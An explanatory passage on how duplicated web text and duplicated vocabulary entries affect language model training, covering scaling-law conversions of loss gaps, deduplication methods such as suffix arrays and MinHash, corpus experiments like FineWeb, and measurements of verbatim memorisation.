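# Duplicated training text and duplicated vocabulary in language models

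## What duplication is and how its effects are measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. After each batch of predictions, they adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make later ones slightly better. The writing may contain the same passage many times, and the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of units into which it divides text, may hold several entries for what a reader would call one word. Either kind of duplication can waste data and computing power, and a model trained on a passage often enough may also store it word for word.

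### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words, and replaces each one with its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The positions are arbitrary. For example, "now" might be entry 812 and "Now" entry 5,377, and it is impossible to work out from the two numbers that they stand for the same word. For every entry the model keeps an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in one small model) that represents the token in all later calculations. Embeddings start out random, so any similarity between the embeddings of "now" and "Now" comes from training.

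During training, a language model takes the tokens so far and assigns every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that did come next more probable. The loss on a token is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, so it is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. Researchers mostly report held-out loss, which is the average loss on text kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of this average.

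If a model gives the four tokens of a held-out text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its loss is the average of the natural logarithms of 2, 4, 8 and 4. These are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, and their average is 1.39. The perplexity is e raised to the power 1.39, which is 4, so the model did as well as if it had faced four equally likely choices at every step. A small increase in loss raises perplexity by about the same fraction, so a loss higher by 0.02 means a perplexity about 2 per cent higher. Some papers use logarithms to base 2 and divide by the length of the text in bytes, so loss figures from different papers often cannot be compared directly.

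### Repeated evidence and divided evidence

Repeated text gives the model the same evidence many times. If a legal notice appears on five hundred websites, the model soon predicts it well, and the remaining copies take up training steps that new text could have filled. Duplicated vocabulary divides the evidence about one word among several vocabulary entries. If a corpus contains "now" six hundred times and "Now" four hundred times, each embedding represents only its own share of the thousand instances. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that entries differing only in capitals, spaces or a plural ending make up 35 to 46 per cent of the vocabularies of several widely used models.

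For both duplicated text and duplicated tokens, it matters whether what a model learns from one copy carries over to the other, but the problem arises in opposite ways. Learning from a text carries over almost completely to an exact duplicate, so the second copy adds little. For duplicate tokens, complete carry-over would be ideal, because otherwise the model needs more text to learn the same thing twice. A translation or paraphrase of a text lies somewhere in between, since it may add something new, and the model may or may not connect it with the original.

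A copy is also less useful than a fresh example, and can even do harm, for a statistical reason. Every passage has chance features, such as an odd turn of phrase or two words that happen to appear together. Across independent passages, these features push the model's parameters in different directions and their effects largely cancel, but copies of one passage push the parameters the same way every time. The sum of r independent errors typically grows like the square root of r, whereas r copies of one error add up to r times that error. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) bases a simple regression model of repetition damage on this difference.

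### Memorising and generalising at once

Memorisation means learning a particular text so well that the model can reproduce it, or predict it far better than unseen text. Generalisation means doing well on text that the model was not trained on. A model can do both in the same period of training, because adjusting its parameters to fit a passage can capture patterns that recur across many texts, such as grammar and common facts, as well as patterns peculiar to that passage, such as a telephone number.

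Suppose that after one epoch (one full pass over the training text) a model's loss is 3.0 on both the training text and held-out text, which it never trains on. After four epochs the loss is 2.5 on the training text and 2.8 on the held-out text, so the model has improved on both, but more on the text it has seen. After thirty epochs the figures are 1.0 and 3.1. The model is now overfitting, meaning that further training lowers the loss on the training text but raises it on other text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this pattern for models of 300 million parameters trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens, with held-out loss falling at first and rising after too many passes.

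*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two effects in one formula. Repeated tokens keep lowering one part of the loss, while a separate penalty grows with every pass. The difference between loss on seen and unseen text therefore measures memorisation and is a poor guide to quality. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports an experiment in which replaying each block of text several times in a row nearly eliminated that difference but made held-out loss worse.

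### The Chinchilla scaling law

A loss gap of 0.02 means little by itself. To interpret it, researchers need to know how much loss normally falls when a model gets more text, and the standard description comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This DeepMind group trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with one formula. It has the name of the model that they then built with its help, Chinchilla:

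$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because the next word of a text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the additional loss from a model being too small to represent all the patterns in language, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants.

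Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, a quantity called compute. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more in the backward calculation that works out the adjustments. With fixed compute, a larger model must therefore train on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by setting the slope of the loss to zero. The best number of tokens per parameter varies as C to the power (α − β)/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents for model size and amount of text in the loss formula, so it hardly changes with compute when the two are nearly equal.

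The constants in the original paper need correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the printed values added to the error. The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. It puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70.

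For a model of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the corrected formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530,

a perplexity of about 12.6. Doubling the text would cut the last term by only 22 per cent, or 0.08, and each further doubling would bring less.

The law also assumes that the model sees each token only once. Hoffmann and colleagues could use training loss in place of held-out loss because the model made each prediction on new text. When text repeats, training loss partly reflects memorisation, and only held-out loss fairly measures how well the model predicts new text.

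### From a loss gap to missing data

Suppose now that a second model of the same size also trains on 20 billion tokens, but that some form of duplication leaves it with a loss of 2.550, which is 0.02 higher. To find the amount of clean text that would give this loss, solve the formula for D:

$$D' = \left(\frac{B}{L - E - A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The data term has risen from 0.356 to 0.376, which is equivalent to training on 17.2 billion tokens. The run has performed like one with 14 per cent less data, so its data efficiency is 86 per cent. Since compute is 6ND, a model of the same size trained on 17.2 billion tokens would also have needed 14 per cent less compute. The figure is almost the same if the equivalent run's model shrinks along with its data. To make up the shortfall, the second model would need about 1/0.86, or 1.16, times as much text.

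A loss increase of 0.02, or less than 1 per cent, corresponds to 14 per cent less training data because the loss curve is shallow. The curve flattens further as the number of training tokens grows, so at a trillion tokens the same increase corresponds to 44 per cent less data.

Chudnovsky and colleagues convert loss directly into compute. They fit L = E + K/C^γ to runs without repetition, use the fit to find how much compute would have reached a given loss, and divide that by the compute actually spent. This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had used to value better training recipes. A gain of 0.67 means that the run reached the same loss as a clean run with two thirds of the compute. Their exponent γ is 0.317, so inverting the fit raises K/(L − E) to a power of about 3, and an error of 1 per cent in L − E becomes an error of about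 3 per cent in the compute figure. The gain is therefore sensitive to the estimate of the floor E, which cannot be observed directly.

Such conversions are more reliable within the range of the experiments. For the example at 20 billion tokens, the original Chinchilla constants (in their unrounded form) and the corrected ones give similar results, 13 and 14 per cent. At a trillion tokens, twice the largest amount in the original experiments, they give 34 and 44 per cent. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, extrapolated from four published sets of training runs to 300 times the largest compute in each. Fits that matched the data equally well differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for the same target loss. Chai and Xiong use a safer method that avoids the formula. They train each model size on several amounts of fresh text and read the equivalent amount off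 that measured curve.

### Two baselines for repeated text

A run on repeated text with U unique tokens and a repeat count of R processes D = R × U tokens. It has less variety than an ordinary run of the same length and more training than an ordinary run on the same unique tokens. Chai and Xiong therefore compare it with two reference runs: a data-matched baseline, which makes one pass over the same U tokens, and a compute-matched baseline, which makes one pass over D fresh tokens. In the table, the baseline losses come from the corrected Chinchilla formula for a model with 1 billion parameters, and the loss of the repeated run is an assumed value.

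| Run | Unique tokens | Tokens processed | Compute (operations) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the same text | 5 billion | 5 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 2.76 |
| Four passes over that text | 5 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.57 |
| One pass over fresh text | 20 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 |

Repetition lowers the loss by 0.19 relative to the data-matched baseline in the first row and raises it by 0.04 relative to the compute-matched baseline in the last row. Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The data-matched baseline is relevant to a team that has run out of text, say in a language with little of it online, and has to decide whether to go on training. A team with plenty of text needs the compute-matched baseline to measure what it loses when copies replace new text. So does anyone deciding whether to remove duplicates from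 a web corpus.

The two can meet in a single number. By the inversion above, a loss of 2.57 corresponds to about 15 billion fresh tokens, call it U_eq. Chai and Xiong define the value of a repeated token as

$$\eta = \frac{U_{eq} - U}{D - U}$$

which here is (15 − 5)/(20 − 5), or about two thirds. Each repeated token has done two thirds of the work of a fresh one. A value of 1 would make repeats as good as new text, and a value of 0 would make them worthless.

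An experiment on repeated training text can be hard to interpret without a baseline trained on fresh text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Galactica models, whose held-out loss fell throughout 4.25 epochs of training. This showed that repetition helped, but with no run on fresh text for comparison, it didn't show how much better new text would have been.

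Duplicated vocabulary needs a different control, a model trained on the same text with one entry per token instead of several. The raw losses of the two models are not comparable. If every token has an identical twin and each is equally likely to appear, even a perfect model must split its probability between them, which adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the loss on every token. Schäfer and colleagues correct for this by adding the twins' probabilities together before they calculate perplexity. They then train the ordinary model on smaller shares of the text to find the share at which it performs as badly as the model with duplicates, which measures the data efficiency directly.

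## Removing duplicates from web text

Most training text for language models comes from web crawls, and much of the web is copied. Newspapers print the same agency story, shops fill one template with thousands of product names, and a crawler that returns to a site collects many of the same pages again. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies text for most open training corpora. According to *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline for turning Common Crawl's monthly snapshots into training data, repeated paragraphs made up 70 per cent of the text in one snapshot.

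*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic measurement of how much these copies harm language models. By the time it was formally published in 2022, deduplication was already becoming routine. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a report on an open model, lists only two larger public models whose developers were known not to have deduplicated their training data in any form.

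### Duplication in four corpora

Lee and colleagues searched four English corpora for duplicates. C4 holds about 360 million web pages, RealNews 31 million news articles, LM1B 30 million single sentences of news commentary, and Wiki-40B 2.9 million Wikipedia pages. The builders of C4 and RealNews had already removed some copies using hashes, short codes computed from a text that are the same for identical texts. C4's builders dropped paragraphs with matching hashes, and RealNews's dropped articles whose first 100 characters matched.

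| Corpus | Near-duplicate training examples | Training tokens in a repeated passage of 50 tokens or more | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

LM1B's low figure for repeated passages is an artefact of length, since 90 per cent of its examples are shorter than 50 tokens. In C4, 1.8 million groups of near-duplicates contained two pages each, but 280 groups held more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest held 250,933. One garbled 61-word passage about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set, which C4's builders had set aside for testing.

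The earlier cleaning had missed so much because many copies differ in a few words. A travel site, for example, had used the same advertisement for flights from Halifax to Basel and from Maui to Dubrovnik, with the countries and months changed. Paragraph hashes don't show that these texts are related. Lee and colleagues therefore used two methods, one for passages that recur word for word and one for whole documents that are nearly the same.

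### Exact passages: suffix arrays

Sorting avoids comparing every passage in a corpus with every other, which would take far too long. The program joins all the documents into one long string and lists its suffixes, where a suffix is everything from a given position to the end. It then sorts the suffixes alphabetically and records their starting positions in a list called the suffix array. For the string "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, so the suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.

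If a passage occurs twice, two suffixes begin with it, and sorting brings suffixes with the same beginning together. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours that share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 2 and 4. The program can find every repeat in the corpus in a single pass by comparing each entry in the array with the next.

Lee and colleagues counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary writing. They inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no accidental ones, and doubled the length to be safe. They removed each matching passage from one of the two documents that shared it and kept the rest of that document. Building the suffix array used to find matches in C4, which contains 350 gigabytes of text, took under 12 hours on one 96-core machine.

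### Near-duplicate documents: MinHash

MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them in full. The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index: the number of word sequences that occur in both documents, divided by the number that occur in at least one. Lee and colleagues used sequences of five words. Pairs of words are enough for a small example with two advertisements:

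- A: book your flight to Basel now
- B: book your flight to Split now

Each document has five word pairs. The documents share three, and there are seven different pairs in all, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, or about 0.43. MinHash applies several hash functions, each of which gives every word pair an arbitrary but fixed number. For each function, it keeps only each document's smallest number.

| Word pair | In | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
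|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book your | A, B | 41 | 35 | 71 | 56 |
| your flight | A, B | 17 | 90 | 44 | 33 |
| flight to | A, B | 63 | 58 | 8 | 77 |
| to Basel | A | 52 | 12 | 39 | 69 |
| Basel now | A | 88 | 66 | 95 | 20 |
| to Split | B | 29 | 47 | 60 | 14 |
| Split now | B | 74 | 81 | 23 | 92 |
| **Smallest in A** | | 17 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Smallest in B** | | 17 | 35 | 8 | 14 |

Each of the seven pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number. If the pair that gets it is in both documents, both keep the same number, and otherwise they keep different ones. The chance that the documents agree under any one hash function is therefore their Jaccard index. The two rows of minimums, called signatures, agree in two places out of four, which gives an estimate of 0.5 for a true value of 0.43. More hash functions give a better estimate, and the length of the signature does not depend on the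 length of the document.

Comparing the signatures of 360 million pages two by two would still mean about 6 × 10^16 comparisons. The program avoids this by cutting each signature into buckets and looking only for documents that have some bucket entirely in common, which it can do with a lookup table. With two buckets of two numbers, A has (17, 12) and (8, 20) while B has (17, 35) and (8, 14). No bucket matches, so the program never considers this pair. In general, if there are r buckets of b numbers each, two documents with Jaccard index s share at least one bucket with probability

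$$1 - (1 - s^{b})^{r}$$

For the two advertisements this is about one third. Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20 numbers, so a pair's chance of becoming a candidate falls steeply, from 99.5 per cent at an index of 0.8 to 30 per cent at 0.7 and 0.04 per cent at 0.5. They then checked the candidates with a slower method, counting a pair as duplicates only if its actual Jaccard index exceeded 0.8 and fewer than about a fifth of the tokens had to change to turn one document into the other. Finally, they linked the matching pairs into clusters and kept one document from each.

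The results of the two methods largely agreed. Of the C4 pages that MinHash removed, 77 per cent also contained a passage that the suffix array had found elsewhere.

### Effects on cost, perplexity and test sets

To test how duplicates affect a model, Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models for about two epochs each, one on the original C4, one on C4 deduplicated with MinHash, and one on C4 without the repeated passages. To measure how much results vary by chance, they also trained three 110-million-parameter models on each corpus, from different random starting points.

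Models trained on the original and deduplicated text had similar perplexity on the C4 validation set as a whole and on its pages that had no duplicate anywhere. The model trained on the original text did much better on validation pages with a near-duplicate in its training set, as expected of a model that had already seen the page. On Wikipedia, the large model trained without repeated passages had a perplexity almost 3 points lower than the one trained on the original text, while chance variation among the small models was about 1 point. This gain is real but modest, and it comes from a single large model per corpus. There is stronger evidence that removing the copies did not harm prediction of new text.

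Deduplication also reduced training time only modestly. The paper's figure of "up to 19% smaller" datasets comes from RealNews. On C4, MinHash shortened the training of the large model from 131 hours to 126. Removing repeated passages did not shorten training, because the length of training depended on the number of pages, which stayed almost the same. Still, MinHash used only about 41.5 kilowatt-hours on C4, while the shorter training run saved an estimated 230.

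The effect on test scores was larger. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 21.77 on the official LM1B validation set. Its perplexity was 10.11 on sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.58 on the rest, so the official figure overstated its performance on new text by about 8 per cent. Choosing between models by such a score tends to favour those that memorise. When a text occurred in both sets, Lee and colleagues therefore deleted only the training copy.

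Duplicates in a test set can also make deduplication look harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens of C4, with and without further deduplication, and evaluated them on ordinary C4 validation text. The models trained on the further deduplicated text had higher loss, probably because the validation text still contained the kinds of template that deduplication had removed from the training text. The best number of epochs was 59 in both cases.

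Deduplication also reduced the share of model output copied from the training data to about a tenth of what it had been. *GPT-NeoX-20B* treats this as sufficient reason to deduplicate the training data of any model meant for public use, even if the model's loss does not improve. However, Lee and colleagues noted a possible drawback that they had not measured. Credits and attributions tend to recur across pages, so deleting repeated passages might remove the statement of who wrote a text.

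### One snapshot or all of them

C4 came from a single Common Crawl snapshot, taken in 2019. Larger corpora combine dozens of snapshots, and a page that stays online for years appears in many of them. Lee and colleagues' experiments therefore did not settle whether to remove copies captured years apart. The results of the best-known test of that question favored keeping them.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus built at the company Hugging Face from 96 snapshots, about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. The team first applied MinHash to all the snapshots together, working from newest to oldest and deleting any page they had already seen. This removed up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model of 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored little better on a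 set of standard tests than one trained on the text with all its copies, and far below one trained on the web corpus from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). The builders of that corpus had compared the wording of pages only within each of 100 separate parts, and between parts had removed only pages with the same web address.

To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication and another on the roughly 460 billion that had been removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The removed text produced the better model. In the samples they read, the surviving text had more advertisements, more meaningless lists of keywords and worse formatting. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of these matched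 RefinedWeb.

The number of copies of a page is some evidence of its quality. Crawlers find a page year after year only if somebody keeps it online, and people republish what they find useful, whereas a spam page often vanishes within months. Suppose a good reference article appears in 50 snapshots and a page of keywords in one. Deduplicating each snapshot separately keeps the ratio at 50 to 1, but deduplicating all of them together makes it 1 to 1. The effect was extreme in the 2013 snapshot, because deduplication kept the newer version of every page that still existed later, so only pages that had since disappeared were left.

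Removing copies within a snapshot had helped, and Penedo and colleagues suggest why removing them across snapshots did not. They hypothesize that most of the benefit comes from thinning out clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, which are templates and boilerplate. Clusters of fewer than about 100 pages, the number of snapshots, may be pages that stayed online from one snapshot to the next, and removing those copies can do harm. They also tried several gentler ways of deduplicating across snapshots, and none did better than deduplicating each snapshot separately.

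The experiment was too small to show much about the drawbacks of training on the same page repeatedly. Its sample of 350 billion tokens was 1.75 per cent of the 20 trillion left after each snapshot was deduplicated separately, so a good article with 50 copies would appear about 0.9 times on average. Global deduplication leaves 4 trillion tokens and one copy of the article, which would appear 0.09 times on average in a sample of the same size. The experiment therefore mainly measured the value of choosing better pages, since the good article was ten times as likely to appear under separate deduplication. A model trained on all 20 trillion tokens would train on that article 50 times.

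Two later projects depart from FineWeb's rule. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), a corpus of mathematical web pages, was deduplicated within each snapshot and then between neighbouring ones, which reduced 9.5 billion pages to 5.4 billion. *Primus* (2025) found that full deduplication was clearly better for cybersecurity text. It selected 1.21 billion tokens on the subject from FineWeb, of which only 0.23 billion remained after deduplication. It then continued training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on this remainder for two epochs, and trained another copy of the model on 0.23 billion tokens drawn from the set before deduplication. The deduplicated text gave significantly better scores on multiple-choice questions about security. The filter had already selected relevant pages, so the number of copies probably added less information, and with so little text each duplicate took the place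 of something new.

### Removing copies, then repeating on purpose

If copy counts are useful, a builder can record them before deleting the copies, then use them to decide how often the model should see each page. Hugging Face did this in its next corpus, *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). It deduplicated each language's text across all snapshots at once, kept one page per cluster of duplicates and recorded the cluster's size. In a last step called rehydration, it restored some repetition, using weights based on the number of duplicates and signs of quality.

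They tested each step on nine languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, with a separate model of 1.46 billion parameters for each language and 350 billion training tokens. Deduplication alone generally raised scores, but the size of the gain varied widely and had no visible relation to how much text a language has online. Rehydration raised scores even in languages where deduplication had done little.

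*K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open 70-billion-parameter model from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, gives the general argument for removing duplicates before giving some documents more weight. The developers began with 48.8 billion documents from 99 snapshots and other collections. A quick search for exact copies left 40.2 billion, and MinHash across the whole collection then removed near-duplicates, favoring curated sources over web pages and recent versions over old ones. Only then did the developers raise the weight of some documents, so that, in their words, "repetition is a design choice, not an accident". If the copies stay in, how often the model trains on a page depends on how often that page was copied on the web, and a legal disclaimer may be repeated thousands of times.

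The weights rise much more slowly than the copy counts. Relative to a web page with no duplicates, a page with 2 to 5 gets a weight of 3, a page with up to 100 gets 5, a page with up to 1,000 gets 8, and a page with more gets 10. The team chose these values by judgement and small trials because they regard duplication as only an indirect sign of quality. Their inspection of the clusters supports this view. Small clusters were often versions of one regularly updated document, such as a yearly staff list, while those with 1,000 or more members were mostly disclaimers and terms of service. It is therefore odd that the largest clusters get the highest weight, but the effect is negligible because they supply less than 0.01 per cent of the training mixture after deduplication.

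Other builders judge quality directly instead of using the copy count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes one of the largest pipelines on record, which started with 245 billion web pages. Removing pages with matching hashes left 97 billion. The engineers then used MinHash to find candidate pairs and confirmed most of them by comparing the wording, but skipped this check for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters. This second stage cut the text from 111.0 to 52.7 trillion tokens, so more than half of the text left after removing exact copies was near-duplicates.

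After further filtering, Reflection's engineers trained a classifier to rank the English pages by quality and divided them into twenty tiers. They kept the best nine and trained on the best pages up to about twice, with an average of about 1.5 passes per page. In smaller-scale trials, this schedule reached the same loss with roughly 10 per cent less compute than sampling the nine tiers evenly. The gain is small but above their 5 per cent threshold for noise. These trials are clearer evidence for deliberate repetition than the FineWeb results because the engineers scaled down the text along with the model, so the small models repeated pages as often as the final one would.

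Deduplication has also become necessary because public corpora overlap. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) assembled 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources to train a model small enough for a phone, and three of their main sources were separate extracts of Common Crawl. They removed exact copies by hash and then used embeddings to find texts close in meaning. This removed 11.6 per cent of the tokens, mostly where the Common Crawl extracts overlapped. They too repeated some sources on purpose, but at most four times.

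All these choices depend on whether a repeated page is more useful for training than a new one. A model learns less from seeing a good page a second time than from seeing a new good page, but it may learn more from the repeat than from a new bad page. A developer with an unlimited supply of good text would have no reason to repeat any of it.

### Repeated passages inside documents

Document-level methods leave a great deal of repetition behind, because two pages with different articles can share a menu, a copyright notice or a long quotation. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) measured this repetition in a web corpus from which MinHash had already removed near-duplicate documents. They split the corpus into lines and found that lines occurring only once made up 54 per cent of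 the text, lines occurring two to four times made up 22 per cent, and lines with more than 20 copies made up 11 per cent. In the samples they read, the most frequent lines were mainly menus, licences and advertisements, while the rarer repeats included ordinary paragraphs and legitimate quotations.

They concluded that a builder should keep several copies of a rare or short repeat and very few of a common or long one. Their rule comes from a side effect of existing practice. A suffix array for trillions of tokens is too large to build, so engineers usually split the corpus into N parts, called shards, and search each part separately. Suppose a passage has C copies scattered at random, and the program deletes it wherever two or more copies fall into the same shard. A given copy then survives only if the other C − 1 all land elsewhere, so the expected number of survivors is

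$$g(C) = C\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

Rare passages keep nearly all their copies, and very common ones lose nearly all. Wang and colleagues wanted this pattern without its dependence on how the engineers happen to split the files. They cut each document at line and sentence breaks, replaced numbers with a placeholder so that dated templates would match, and counted each piece across the entire corpus by its hash. They then treated N as a free setting, at about 33, and made the rule stricter for longer passages. For a passage of L characters, the number of copies to keep is

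$$T(C, L) = \left\lceil 1 + \big(g(C) - 1\big)\left(1 - \frac{L}{512}\right) \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Passages of 512 characters or more keep one copy. With 10 copies in the corpus, a passage of 128 characters keeps 6 and one of 384 characters keeps 3. With 100 copies they keep 4 and 2, and with 200 copies both keep one. To avoid riddling a page with holes, the program deletes a stretch of text only if it comes to at least 100 characters.

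Wang and colleagues tested the rule on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb that still contains copies from different snapshots. They trained a model on 295 billion tokens from each version of the corpus and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks.

| Treatment of the corpus | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
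| MinHash, then suffix arrays within shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 905 billion | 52.90 |

Document-level MinHash removed 84 per cent of the tokens and slightly lowered the score, in line with the FineWeb experiment. Each method that then removed passages raised it again. Keeping exactly one copy of each passage scored lower than keeping a variable number, which is some evidence that moderate repetition is useful at the passage level too. The new rule scored 0.11 points higher than the suffix array, too little to rank the two. Applied without MinHash, the rule scored 52.92 on average, almost the same as with it, but the two versions differed by 2.7 points on one benchmark of school mathematics problems.

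The gain was larger on 562 billion tokens of web pages that contain computer code. The rule removed only 11 per cent of this text, and the average score on five benchmarks, four of them programming tests, rose from 37.98 to 41.40. The only comparison was with a corpus that had no further deduplication, so a simpler method might have achieved much of the same improvement.

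## Repetition and verbatim memorisation

When Lee and colleagues had language models generate text without a prompt, more than 1 per cent of the output from models trained on standard corpora was copied word for word from the training text. Deduplicating the corpora cut that share to about a tenth of its original level. Such copying can reveal somebody's address or reproduce a page of a copyrighted novel. The amount of copying researchers find depends on how they test for it.

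### Testing for memorisation

The usual test for memorisation gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k tokens in the training data and the model, prompted with those k tokens, continues with exactly that string. The model must use greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. In the paper's experiments, the string was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

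This test can miss memorised text, because one wrong token counts as failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact continuation has a probability of 0.143, but including two almost identical versions raises the total to 0.358. The test can also give different results on different computers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-tested sequences from a published list of memorised text and could not reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of them, probably because their hardware and software produced tiny numerical differences from the original.

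The test can also count text as memorised when it was not. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model asked for 2 to the power of 100 may give the right 31 digits because it can do the calculation. One remedy is to give the same prompts to a similar model that trained on different text. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2, which completed about 6 per cent of their passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40 per cent.

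Another test compares the model's loss on its training texts with its loss on similar texts it has not seen. Researchers summarise the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This method can detect memorisation even when it is too weak for the model to reproduce the text.

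### Copy counts in web text

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied unprompted copying in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training text and in the models' output, scaling the second count as if each model had generated as much text as it was trained on. The models generated sequences with ten copies in the training text about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one copy, whereas a model that reproduced its training data in exact proportion would generate them ten times as often. Between one copy and ten, the rate therefore rose roughly with the cube of the copy count. The models still generated sequences far less often than the training data contained them, and almost never generated those with a single copy.

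Kandpal and colleagues left the cause of this steep rise open. Part of it may be arithmetic, since the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If repetition raises the average probability of each token in a 25-token passage from 0.70 to 0.92, the whole passage becomes about 900 times more likely. Training the smallest model for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the amount of copying at every level of duplication.

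Carlini and colleagues studied how GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, copies training text when prompted. The models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books and code. A random sample would have contained almost no heavily duplicated passages, so they grouped passages into narrow ranges by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each range. They repeated this for ten passage lengths between 50 and 500 tokens. They then prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage.

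The share of extractable passages rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so multiplying the copies by a given factor always added about the same number of percentage points. The share also rose log-linearly with model size and prompt length. A tenfold larger model memorised 19 percentage points more, and the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 per cent of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450. These figures come from a sample that deliberately favours duplicated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole Pile. *Shared Path* (2025) found similar trends in multilingual models, where exact completion rose from 0.32 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56 per cent at 13 billion.

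The two studies found curves of different shapes, but they measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Kandpal and colleagues generated text without a prompt and found that copying rose faster than the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues gave the model the beginning of each passage and found that a tenfold increase in copies added a fixed number of percentage points to the share of passages completed. Without a prompt, the model must happen to begin a passage before it can continue it, and this can become many times more likely without becoming common. The prompted share can't exceed 100 per cent. The unprompted rate is the better guide to accidental copying in ordinary use, and the prompted share is the better guide to what someone who already has part of a text could recover.

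### Copies inserted at random

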